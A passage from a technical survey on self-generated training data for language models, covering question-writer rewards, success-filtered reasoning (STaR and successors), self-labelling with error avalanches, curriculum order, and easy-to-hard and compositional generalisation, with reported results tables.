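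Sundaram and colleagues tested for this problem by training three teachers with a reward for moderate difficulty. They measured variety with a score that estimates how many distinct ideas a set of 128 questions contains. Questions from the untrained model scored 35, questions from teachers rewarded for student progress scored 32 to 35, and questions from teachers rewarded for difficulty scored 11. One of the three difficulty-trained teachers produced questions that helped students little or not at all on any of the target sets, while at least one of the others worked well. More of the difficulty-trained teachers' questions had correct answers (55%), so their weakness was probably a lack of variety, not accuracy.

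### Gains that fade

R-Zero improved quickly at first and then declined. These are average mathematics scores for models of three sizes:

| Parameters | Start | Step 15 | Step 30 | Step 45 | Step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Larger models kept their gains for longer. The later rounds either didn't help or did harm, but "collapse" is too strong a word because all three models finished well above where they started.

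Wrong answers are a likely cause. As the questions became harder, the solver's most common answer, which served as the label, was wrong more often. VentureBeat reported that label accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. This is an auto-induced shift in both the questions and their answers. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving through the third round, and SOAR's students improved with even less accurate answers. Loss of variety in the questions could also contribute. R-Zero's penalty compares wording within one batch, so it can't stop the writer from repeating the same idea in different words or in later batches.

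R-Zero's training would not reveal the decline, because the writer can keep earning high rewards for questions that divide the solver's answers evenly, whether or not the solver is improving at anything else. Only the outside tests showed that progress had stopped. A designer who uses such a system should therefore keep a sample of root questions for testing, even if no root questions are used in training.

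### Staying close to the target without copying it

*CompassPlay* offers a cheaper connection to the target than training a student. It compares two *gradients*, the directions in which training would change the model's parameters. One comes from the generated question and the other from a small set of reference problems. For a small training step of size η, the reduction in error on the reference problems is approximately

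η × (g · g_ref),

where g and g_ref are the two gradients and the dot is the usual product of two vectors. The question-writer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them, so it depends on direction but not on length. Two questions that are equally difficult can then get different rewards.

The researchers tested this on Absolute Zero's programming tasks, with 32 mathematics problems as the reference set. The writer never saw those problems, and the solver never trained on them.

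| Question-writer's reward | Coding average | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| None (only the solver is rewarded) | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty, as in Absolute Zero | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Similarity to the reference gradient | 58.4% | 50.4% |

Most of the improvement came without any reward for the question-writer. The difficulty reward helped a little with coding but not with mathematics, where the gradient reward was 2.7 points better. The mathematics results varied a lot between the three runs, and the version without a reward ran only once, so the ranking is less certain than the overall gain from practice.

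Rewarding a close connection to the target creates a different problem, copying, when the writer can see the target. In a second experiment, the writer read a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one, and the reward compared the two proofs' gradients. Copying the theorem was an easy way to get a matching gradient, and by the 75th round, 96% of the new theorems that qualified for a reward were near-copies, often with only the names changed. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) describes a similar tendency in a system that splits a hard problem into a tree, writes harder versions of the leaves, and combines them into new problems level by level. Without a limit on how easy the combined problems could be, the question-writer tended to produce simple paraphrases.

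Copying fell below 0.5% when the gradient reward was multiplied by a measure of how different the new theorem's wording was. Rewarding only different wording also stopped the copying, but the solver then proved slightly fewer target theorems than with a difficulty reward. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) instead uses a language model to score how well each new theorem relates to an unsolved target, and combines that score with difficulty.

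With both parts of its reward, *CompassPlay* needed 40% less computation than training with the difficulty reward to prove the same number of targets. After 150 rounds the totals were nearly equal, at 2,031 and 2,010 of 3,323 theorems. In this experiment, choosing questions closer to the targets saved computation but barely changed how many theorems the solver eventually proved.

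## Reasoning models trained on the questions they already solve

A designer who has a set of questions with known answers can leave the questions alone and have the model write only the reasoning. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, did this with GPT-J, an early open language model with 6 billion parameters. One round works like this:

1. The model reads a few worked examples, then writes out its reasoning and an answer for each training question.
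2. A program keeps the reasoning that ended in the right answer and discards the rest.
3. The original GPT-J trains on what is left, and the resulting model writes the reasoning for the next round.

This method is expert iteration with an answer key in place of the search. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it reached 68.8%, compared with 60.0% for a GPT-J trained to answer without reasoning. The method doesn't split questions, so every training question is a root question. The training distribution still moves away from the root distribution because step 2 removes the questions the model gets wrong.

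### How success changes the mix

Let D(q) be the probability of drawing question q, and p(q) the probability that the model solves it in one attempt. An attempt puts q into the training data with probability D(q)p(q). Dividing by the total over all questions gives the training distribution:

T(q) = D(q) · p(q) / Σ D(q′) · p(q′).

Suppose half of the questions are easy, with a success rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a success rate of 10%. Out of 1,000 attempts, 450 correctly answer an easy question and 50 correctly answer a hard one, so the kept data are 90% easy and 10% hard. A question that the model never solves is absent from the kept data, however often people ask it.

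The tilt toward easy questions doesn't compound if each round draws its questions from D again. If training raises the success rate from 90% to 95% on easy questions and from 10% to 50% on hard ones, the hard questions' share of the next round's data grows to 34%. But if a designer drew the next round's questions from the kept data and the success rates stayed at 90% and 10%, the easy questions' share would reach 98.8% after two rounds.

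Weighting questions by success has some justification. Zelikman and colleagues show that STaR approximates a reinforcement learning method for maximising average accuracy, and that method gives the correct solutions to each question a total weight of D(q)p(q). Giving every question equal weight instead amounts to maximising the average of log p(q), which rises far more when a success rate goes from 1% to 2% than when it goes from 90% to 91%. Easy questions also influence the model less than the 90% figure suggests, because a model learns little from solutions it was already almost certain to write.

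In practice, the tilt toward easy questions is large. In *AdaSTaR*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) counted how often each question entered the training data during ten rounds on a set of science questions. Hard questions appeared once or twice and easy ones 10 to 13 times. Across six datasets, 72% of the questions in the least-trained quarter were still in that quarter three rounds later. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined a widely used training set of machine-written solutions to the MATH problems. The set had no solutions for 51.1% of the problems at the hardest level. That level had the most problems in the original collection but accounted for only 10.5% of the machine-written solutions.

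### Giving the model the answer

A training loop that uses only the model's correct solutions stalls when the model stops solving new questions. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the right answer as a hint for each question it had failed, and asked for reasoning that led to that answer. They removed the hint from the training examples so that the model appeared to have found the answer alone.

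On CommonsenseQA, hints raised the share of training questions used from 69.7% to 86.7%, and accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps, hints supplied only 0.5% of the training questions, and accuracy rose from 10.1% to 10.7% in a run that also had ten extra rounds. The difference makes sense because it is easy to write an explanation that ends in a given multiple-choice option, but knowing the final total of a calculation gives little help in working out the steps.

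Hints bring the hard questions back into the training mix, but the solutions are less reliable. In early tests for *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) found that hints produced many more solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning, so they didn't use hints. Koh and colleagues turned hints off for mathematics because hints made the results worse.

### Keeping more answers to hard questions

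The alternative is to make more attempts at hard questions, or to keep fewer of the answers to easy ones. Singh and colleagues made 32 attempts at each MATH problem and kept at most ten correct solutions. Tong and colleagues tried two other rules. One collects the same number of correct solutions for every question, and the other collects a number proportional to how often the model fails. Applied to the example above, the rules give these mixes:

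| Rule | Easy | Hard | Attempts per solution kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every correct solution | 90% | 10% | 2.0 |
| Make 32 attempts, keep at most 10 solutions | 76% | 24% | 4.8 |
| Same number for every question | 50% | 50% | 5.6 |
| Number proportional to failure rate | 10% | 90% | 9.1 |

Singh and colleagues did not test their limit separately, so its effect is unknown. Tong and colleagues did compare their rules with the ordinary filter, using about 590,000 training examples each time. These are average scores on six mathematics tests:

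| Model trained | Every correct solution | Same number per question | Proportional to failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

The gains are clear for the two weaker models and about one point or less for the stronger ones. Tong and colleagues suggest that the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these questions, in which case new questions would help more than new solutions. On GSM8K, the easiest of the six tests for these models, the rule that favours hard questions scored 0.6 to 1.4 points below the ordinary filter with all four models. A designer who expects mostly easy root questions would therefore have little reason to use that rule.

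Easy and hard questions also needed different numbers of training solutions. In small training sets, the failure-rate rule could leave some easy questions with no solutions, and guaranteeing one for each easy question raised the GSM8K score by about 8 points. Guaranteeing one solution for each hard question under the ordinary filter hardly helped on MATH.

Collecting the solutions took about 150 million attempts and 160 days on one A100 GPU. All the solutions came from a single model already trained for mathematics, so these experiments test the effect of the mix of questions, but not what happens when a model repeatedly learns from itself.

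### More hard questions, more lucky answers

Keeping every solution with the right final answer keeps lucky guesses along with good reasoning, and the share of lucky guesses is larger on hard questions. Suppose a question has five options, and the model guesses whenever its reasoning fails. On an easy question, it reasons correctly in 90% of attempts and guesses right in another 2%, so about 2% of the kept solutions are lucky. On a hard question, it reasons correctly in 10% of attempts and guesses right in another 18%, so about 64% of the kept solutions are lucky.

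Koh and colleagues observed a much milder version of this effect. When they favoured hard questions, flawed reasoning behind correct answers became 9% more common on average. They used GPT-4o to judge the reasoning in 100 solutions per method on each of four datasets.

Their full method, AdaSTaR, adjusts the mix of easier and harder questions to the model's strength. Questions the model has gone longest without attempting come first in a queue, and ties go to the question with the lowest success rate at its last attempt. If the model's current training accuracy is α, only the first fraction α² of the questions attempted in a round go to the back of the queue. At 50% accuracy, the first quarter goes to the back, and the rest, which tend to be easier, come up again soon. This extra practice on easier questions fades as accuracy rises.

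AdaSTaR had the best accuracy on all six datasets and used 58.6% less computation on average than the most accurate alternative. It also stops making attempts as soon as it has enough correct solutions for the round, which may account for some of the saving.

### Rare solutions to the same question

A model can also become too narrow within a single question, by practising its usual solution and neglecting other correct ones. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described in the previous section, balances hard and easy questions, but this doesn't prevent the narrowing. It gives a correct answer an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) when the success rate is p, which is 3 for the hard questions in the example and ⅓ for the easy ones. Correct answers to hard questions are one-ninth as common but count nine times as much, so both kinds of question get the same total weight.

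*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) found that GRPO still favours common solutions over rare ones. They trained a theorem prover on statements in Lean and ranked its correct proofs of each theorem by how likely the original model was to write them. Training usually made the most likely proofs more probable, but almost never did so for the least likely ones. The trained prover did much better than the original with up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse with 512.

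If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is ½, raising p by a fifth adds 10 percentage points with one attempt and practically nothing with 512. When p is 1/512, the same relative increase makes almost no difference with one attempt but raises the success rate over 512 attempts from 63% to 70%. A prover that can make many attempts and check them all therefore gains most from making the correct proofs it seldom writes more likely.

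The researchers changed the reward for a correct proof to

1 − 0.25 × (G − rank) / G,

where G is the number of attempts (32) and the likeliest attempt has rank 1. The likeliest proof earns about 0.76 and the rarest earns 1, while a wrong proof still earns nothing. If 31 of the 32 attempts are correct, the likeliest proof earns less than the group's average, so training makes it less likely even though it is valid.

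They compared how many of 9,600 training theorems each version proved in a single pass, with 32 attempts per theorem:

| Version | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 7,707 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| Reward for rare proofs | 8,023 |
| Both | 8,065 |

The last three versions also had a stronger penalty for departing from the original model, but that penalty alone did not improve results much. The best version proved 358 more theorems than the untrained model, about a fifth of those the untrained model had missed. Extra updates help because GRPO limits how far one batch can raise the probability of any answer. Once the common proofs reach that limit, further updates raise the probability of the rare ones.

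The benefit was smaller in a final, larger run. With 128 attempts per theorem, the new prover proved 88.8% of held-out theorems, compared with 87.5% for an existing prover trained with GRPO. On miniF2F, the new prover scored 50.6% and the existing one scored 51.2%. Both differences are about as large as the variation between repeated trials.

### One digit longer each round

STaR's filter can also produce an unplanned curriculum. When Zelikman and colleagues trained GPT-J on addition without hints, it generally stayed poor at adding n-digit numbers until it was good at adding (n − 1)-digit numbers. Easy sums made up most of the early training data and prepared the model for the next length.

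In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) made this progression deliberate and used no answer key for the harder problems. They first trained a network with 14 million parameters on two million correct sums of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. In each later round, the network answered 50,000 sums that were one digit longer, and the researchers added its answers to the training data without checking them. Half of the training examples came from the newest data and half from all the earlier data. The network reached nearly perfect accuracy on sums of 100 digits.

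In iterated amplification, the training target for a hard question comes from the answers to easier ones. Here the target is the network's direct guess at a problem slightly beyond its training, so the method depends entirely on the network's ability to generalise. Losses in accuracy also compound over the 84 rounds from 16 to 100 digits, so the network must have lost far less than 1% per round.

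Harder tasks needed a filter to remove wrong answers. Accuracy on sums written in the usual order collapsed after a few rounds because the network learned from wrong answers, many of which were missing digits. Lee and colleagues began discarding answers that were much shorter than the longest in the same batch. With this filter, a network that started from 10-digit sums stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits.

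For multiplication, they started with numbers of up to five digits and lengthened one of the two numbers by one digit per round, because going straight to six-by-six problems had worked badly. The network wrote out its intermediate steps. After seven rounds without filtering the answers, it got 13.7% of six-by-six problems right. The researchers then trained five networks in parallel and kept an answer only if at least four agreed and it wasn't too short. With this filter, results were nearly perfect on six-by-six problems by the same round and on nine-by-nine problems by round 31.

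Filtering by agreement skews the training data again, this time towards problems on which the networks agree. The skew evidently did little harm here, since all problems of a given length need the same procedure. It could matter more where questions of similar length need different methods.

### How many wrong labels are too many

Lee and colleagues call the collapse an *error avalanche*. Wrong answers at one length make the network less accurate at the next, so it produces more wrong answers. To find out how much error causes a collapse, they added false answers to the addition data after round 5 or round 20 and continued for five more rounds. Accuracy held until the share of false answers passed a certain level, then crashed. That level was higher at round 20 than at round 5.

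Answers with missing digits or digits that were off by one, which resemble the network's own mistakes, did more damage than random numbers of the right length. This may be because a network can learn a regular mistake as a rule, which it can't do with random answers.

Two results give a rough idea of how much error leads to collapse, though no single error rate marks the point. In multiplication, single networks labelled five-by-six problems with an average accuracy of 31%. Keeping only the labels that four of five networks agreed on raised this to 93.3%, and only these filtered labels were accurate enough to sustain progress. The researchers also trained ten networks on sums of up to 10 digits and had each label between 10,000 and 1 million 11-digit sums. For networks that were less than 98% accurate on those sums, more self-labelled data made the results worse on both 11 and 12 digits.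 The other networks showed no clear pattern. The researchers used 98% only to sort the networks, so the true threshold could be higher or lower.

More training doesn't correct the wrong labels. When Lee and colleagues retested the network on 19-digit sums it had answered wrongly, its accuracy on them fell further with each round. It could still improve on longer sums, apparently by treating the wrong examples as exceptions.

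The method also needs a reliable way to rank problems by difficulty. Arithmetic problems can be ranked by their number of digits, but questions in ordinary language have no such scale. In one test, a faster schedule reached multiplication of two ten-digit numbers in 19 rounds instead of 41, but choosing the problem lengths for each round required the true answers.

### Shorter versions of the same question

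*Ladders of Thought* (Liu, Magelinski and colleagues, 2026) ranks questions by the number of reasoning steps left to do. It starts from a question with a worked solution and replaces the facts used in the first step with that step's conclusion. For example, the original question might be how many pens Ann has left if she buys 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 5. In the first rewrite, she has 12 pens and gives away 5. In the second, she has 7 pens left. Each rewrite is what remains of the root question once some of its sub-questions are answered. It has the same final answer as the original, unlike the easier variants of integrals in the previous section.

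GPT-5-mini wrote the rewrites and the worked solutions, so the smaller models in these experiments learned from a stronger model and not from their own successes. GPT-5 checked 500 rewrites and judged that 98.0% were easier than the original and 98.6% had the same answer. During training, a scheduler regularly measures accuracy at each number of steps and gives the model more practice at the numbers of steps where accuracy has recently risen.

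Liu and colleagues compared this with training on GPT-5-mini's solutions to the original GSM8K questions alone. With five attempts per question, the rewrites raised the score of a model with 2.7 billion parameters from 31.0% to 34.0% on GSM8K, and from 8.3% to 40.4% on AddSub, a set of short addition and subtraction problems. The original training questions take at least two steps, so the model trained only on them probably had too little practice with short problems. If so, easier rewrites would help most on test questions that resemble them, which fits the small gain on GSM8K.

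Too many easy rewrites made the results worse. A model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 38.7% accuracy on five mathematics tests with rewrites up to one step down, 46.1% with rewrites up to three steps down, and 42.6% with all of them. In the full GSM8K set, 45% of the questions need one step or none, and the original questions make up less than a quarter. A long question contributes more rewrites than a short one, just as a root question with a large tree contributes more sub-questions to the induced distribution. The scheduler can change how often each group appears, but it evidently did not fully compensate for the excess of easy rewrites.

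Training on the rewrites helped less reliably with questions that combine facts from several texts. The models trained on science questions with step-by-step explanations, and most improved on new questions of that kind. On MuSiQue, which tests these multi-hop questions, one model's score rose from 14.2% to 39.2% while another's fell from 43.6% to 24.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that MuSiQue depends more on finding facts and identifying the right people and places, which rewriting the steps of an argument does not teach.

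## Controlled experiments on easy questions, parts and combinations

In most of the systems described so far, the mix of training questions changed together with something else, such as the source of the answers or the amount of training. Some researchers have instead kept the amount of training fixed and varied only the mix of questions or their order. Most of them use synthetic tasks, in which a program generates problems of known difficulty that the model can't have seen before. This makes the comparisons cleaner, but it's unclear how far the results apply to questions that people write.

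### Does the order matter?

In 2009, Bengio and colleagues argued for training on easy examples first. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) credits them with formalising the idea for machine learning and showing that it improved training speed and final performance on several tasks. However, *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study, *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020), as evidence that no particular order reliably beats a random one.

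Mordig and colleagues reached the same conclusion for language models. They used two kinds of synthetic word problem and a set of logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They compared random order with several schedules, including easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy, and gave each the same number of training updates. In one kind of word problem, each step uses the result of the step before. The models trained on problems with one to five steps. These are their scores on problems with 11 to 18 steps, after reinforcement learning:

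| Model | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 69% | 75% | 76% |

Practice on short problems helped with long ones, sometimes enormously, but the order of the problems made almost no difference. The researchers compared only the final results, so a good order could still speed up the early stages of training.

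The order of training problems can affect which ones a model ends up good at. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), which also uses reinforcement learning on logical reasoning tasks, training favoured whichever problems came last, whether the order was easy-to-hard or hard-to-easy. Neither order did as well overall as a uniform mix. The likely reason is that a model partly forgets what it practised first. Mixing in 20% of earlier material helped most with the earlier or easier problems, which fits this explanation.

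*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) reports that in *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, models did better on ordered data than on the same data shuffled. However, the researchers ran this comparison on three schedules that had peaked early and used only the data up to each peak, a choice that favours the ordered runs.

### How simple examples can reveal a hidden rule

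Easy examples provably help with learning *parity* problems. In a parity problem, the input is a row of switches, and the answer is whether an even or odd number of the switches in a hidden set are on. The learner sees inputs with their answers and has to work out which switches are in the set. If the set contains ten of 100 switches, there are about 17 trillion possible sets.

If each switch is on half the time, knowing one switch doesn't help the learner predict the answer, because the other nine are equally likely to make the total even or odd. Knowing nine of the ten doesn't help either. A neural network learns through small adjustments that each reduce its error, but here a nearly correct guess about the set predicts the answer no better than a random one.

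If only one switch is on, the answer is "odd" exactly when that switch belongs to the hidden set, so 100 such examples, one per switch, identify the whole set. Inputs with few switches on are called *sparse*, and inputs with about half on are called *dense*.

Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, studied data that contain both sparse and dense inputs. They proved that, in some cases, a small network can learn the parity if it trains on the sparse examples first, but no standard fully connected network, even a larger one, can learn it from randomly ordered examples without extra training steps. When sparse examples are rare and the data are shuffled, most of each training step comes from dense inputs, which provide no useful direction for learning.

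The sparse examples help because each one isolates a part of the hidden rule. Word problems with fewer steps don't necessarily do this, which may be why Mordig and colleagues saw no benefit from putting them first.

### Short chains before long ones

The strongest evidence for order in language models comes from Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*. They took school mathematics problems from GSM8K and chained them so that each answer supplies a number in the next problem. One of their chains has three links:

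1. Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. How much does she earn? The answer is 10.
2. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times the first answer. She has half the money, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice that. How much more does she need? The answer is 5.
3. James writes a letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the number of pages in each letter is the second answer. How many pages does he write in a year? The answer is 1,040.

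The model earned a reward only if the last answer was right. In the staged version, a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters trained on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, with 200 steps at each length. The other versions used the same amount of computation. The table gives accuracy by length of chain:

| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% |
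| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% |
| Lengths one to five in random order | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Lengths one to five in stages | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% |

Motwani and colleagues explain the advantage of stages with a simplified model of training. If a batch contains N answers and the model gets the whole chain right with probability s, the ratio of signal to noise in a training step is proportional to N × s. A model that gets each link right half the time completes a ten-link chain once in 1,024 attempts, so it needs a batch about 500 times as large as for a single link to keep the same ratio. In general, the batch has to grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

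Staged training avoids this by adding a link only when the model handles the earlier ones reliably. The batch size then needs to grow only in proportion to the chain's length. To reach a 50% success rate on ten-link chains, the model must get each new link right about 93% of the time before the next one is added.

The experiment didn't follow that rule, since training moved on from chains of two when the model still got only 56% of them right. The theory also compares staged training with training on the longest chains alone, so it doesn't explain the failure of the random mix, which included plenty of short chains that the model could often solve. Accuracy on chains of two fell from 35% to 13% with the random mix. A weak signal might have left it unchanged, so something in that run seems to have gone wrong. Mordig and colleagues saw no such harm from random mixing. The result from *h1* is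 therefore good evidence for including short chains before very long ones, but weaker evidence that a well-tuned random mix would fail.

Motwani and colleagues also varied the number of examples in each stage. Training on somewhat more short chains and fewer long ones gave about the same accuracy as training on equal numbers, but took more computation. This is useful because long problems with reliable answers usually cost more to collect.

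### From easy questions to hard ones

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, asked whether easy questions can stand in for hard ones that people struggle to label correctly. They used existing question sets on science, general knowledge and school mathematics. Their measure compares three versions of a model, all tested on hard questions:

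share of the gap recovered = (trained on easy − untrained) / (trained on hard − untrained).

Hase and colleagues found that training on easy questions usually improved a model's accuracy on hard questions by 70% to 100% as much as training on hard ones did. For example, if a model answers 50% of hard questions correctly without training, 60% after training on hard questions, and 58% after training on easy ones, easy training has produced 80% of the improvement. When hard questions cost more to collect or had more wrong labels, easy ones could be the better choice.

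In that study, "training" includes both adjusting the model's parameters and putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. Ten examples can't teach much science. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples instead draw out knowledge the model already has, and that this works about equally well for hard questions. If so, the result is weaker evidence about training that has to build a new skill.

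Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, were less optimistic. They estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models on six public question sets. In their method, which comes from educational testing, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers correctly half the time, and one whose ability is one unit higher does so 73% of the time. The researchers sorted each question set into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time, and tested them on the others. The benefit shrank as the difficulty gap between the training and test groups widened, and when the gap was large, trained models sometimes did worse than untrained ones.

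The disagreement comes partly from how difficulty is measured. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. Kordi and colleagues found that these often correlate weakly with what models find difficult. The number of steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. Questions that people consider easy may therefore include many that are hard for a model. This can't be the full explanation, because Hase and colleagues also tried a model-based measure and still found strong transfer.

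The two studies also use different baselines. Kordi and colleagues tested whether training improved on models that had already learned to follow instructions, while Hase and colleagues compared training on easy questions with training on hard ones. If training on hard questions adds only two points, training on easy ones can recover most of that gain and still help very little.

Results from reinforcement learning also seem to conflict. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), training on hard tasks alone did much worse than training on easy tasks or on all of them. Kordi and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Pikus and colleagues in which training on the hardest examples did best. The first study used human ratings of difficulty and the second used a model's own results, so the "hard" questions may have been mostly too hard for the model to solve in the first study and just solvable in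 the second. With GRPO, the method Pikus and colleagues used, a model learns nothing from a question it never solves.

A change of form can hinder transfer more than a change of difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on easy planning problems improved results on harder ones with every method except plain imitation of worked solutions. When the test presented the same procedure in a different form, the benefit was almost zero or negative. Sub-questions often differ from root questions in both form and difficulty, so an experiment that varies only difficulty probably makes transfer look easier than it is.

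### Training on single skills

An easy question can be a complete problem, while a single skill is only one step of a problem. Learning the steps doesn't guarantee that a model can combine them, as the compositionality gap in question answering showed. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 25 string functions that had meaningless names such as `func_16`. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "tihess" into "tihes". Another reverses a string, so applying it next gives "sehit".

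A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters first learned what each function does. The researchers then gave it reinforcement learning on single functions, on pairs, or on a mix of the two. They hid the definitions, so the model had to remember them. They tested it on functions that the reinforcement learning had not used.

Training on single functions raised the model's accuracy on them to about 90%, but it got fewer than 25% of pairs and almost no triples right. If combining functions added no difficulty beyond an independent 10% chance of error at each step, it would have got 81% of pairs and 73% of triples right.

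*h1* shows a similar shortfall. The model trained only on single problems solved 86.8% of them. At that rate, it would be expected to solve 75% of chains of two and 65% of chains of three, but it solved 37% and 21%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long problems require separate skills, such as keeping track of earlier results.

The errors in the string experiment support this. On triples, the model trained on single functions mostly ignored some of the functions or combined them incorrectly. After training on pairs, it never ignored the combination, and most of its remaining errors were mistakes in carrying out a single function.

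### Training on pairs and testing on more

Training on pairs also helped with longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing mathematics problems into pairs, in a similar way to *h1*, and trains models on them. The table compares results on combinations of three. The first two rows, from Yuan and colleagues, use synthetic tasks, and the other two use ordinary mathematics problems joined artificially.

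| Test | Before | After training on single problems | After training that included pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three string functions | About 5% | Near 0% | About 30% |
| Countdown with three numbers | 17% | 20% | 35% |
| Three chained school problems (*h1*) | 20% | 21% | 29% |
| Three joined mathematics problems (*Composition-RL*, 4 billion parameters) | – | 40% | 69% |

In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The models in that row had learned the basics of Countdown but did all their reinforcement learning on strings. Practice at combining string functions therefore helped them combine arithmetic operations. A model that hadn't learned the basics of Countdown failed completely, so practice at combining parts doesn't replace knowing them.

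The training method mattered as well as the questions. Yuan and colleagues also trained a model on pairs by having it imitate its own correct answers, much as in STaR. That model reached 15% on new pairs and never exceeded 2.6% on triples, whereas a model trained on the same problems with reinforcement learning reached 64% and 27%. Mordig and colleagues found that imitation training sometimes made models worse at long problems.

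A model may need some success with simple combinations before reinforcement learning can make it better at combining. *Select and Improve* (2026) used synthetic problems that chain calculations in a finite number system. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations worked well if the model had already seen worked examples of chains of two. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model knew every part. The paper describes this result as in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. The conflict could arise because Yuan and colleagues trained their model on pairs, some of which it could already solve given enough attempts, while the model in *Select and Improve* started on longer chains.

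The shape of a combination matters as well as its size. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each Countdown solution as a tree. For example, (a + b) × (c + d) makes a shallow, balanced tree, while a + (b × (c − d)) makes a deeper one that leans to the right. Models trained with reinforcement learning generalized to problems with more numbers and to tree shapes that hadn't appeared in training. They learned the shallow, balanced trees first and remained unreliable on trees that lean to the right.

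Training on chained problems also improved results on unchained ones. After staged training, the model from *h1* solved 10.5% of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult high-school competition, compared with 5.1% before training and 6.9% after ordinary training on GSM8K. On the easier MATH-500, it solved 69.2% after staged training, compared with 64.2% before training and 66.2% after ordinary training. But scores on a set of geometry problems fell slightly.

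### Why whole tasks teach the parts more readily

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared transfer from single-step tasks to combined tasks with transfer in the opposite direction, using synthetic tasks on data structures such as lists and search trees. In a single-step task, a model might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a combined task, it might then delete the first item and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

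Training on single steps improved those steps but did little for combined tasks, while training on combined tasks improved both. The difference grew when tasks alternated between insertion and deletion, and it was largest when a task split into branches whose results had to be combined at the end. In a small trial with realistic requests to use software tools, training on single calls didn't prepare the model well for requests that needed several. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure in mathematics, where models that had mastered two skills separately could rarely solve problems that required both.

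He et al. trained both models for the same number of training steps. A combined task contains several operations, so the model trained on combined tasks also got more practice with each operation. This may explain some of its advantage, but it doesn't explain why the other model could do the individual operations well and still fail to combine them.

Their theoretical explanation resembles the mismatch coefficient for game players. Let ε be the average error on single-step practice. The probability of failing a combined task is at most

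C × ε,

where C is the largest ratio, over all situations, of how often a situation comes up in a combined task to its share of the practice. For a task with ten steps, C is at least 10. If the practice matches the situations perfectly, a 1% error rate on single steps allows at most a 10% failure rate on whole tasks. But suppose that one step per task, on average, involves an almost empty list, and that such lists make up only 1% of the practice. C is then at least 100, and the same 1% error rate is compatible with failing every task.

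Tasks with branches can be worse, because the model may have to choose between several possible next steps. Single-step practice never involves this choice, so even perfect accuracy there doesn't guarantee success on tasks with branches.

Errors don't accumulate in the other direction, from combined tasks to single steps. If a mistake in the first step of a combined task always ruins the result, a model that completes 95% of combined tasks must get that step right at least 95% of the time. This guarantee covers only the kinds of step that can come first.

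### When the training mix should differ from the test

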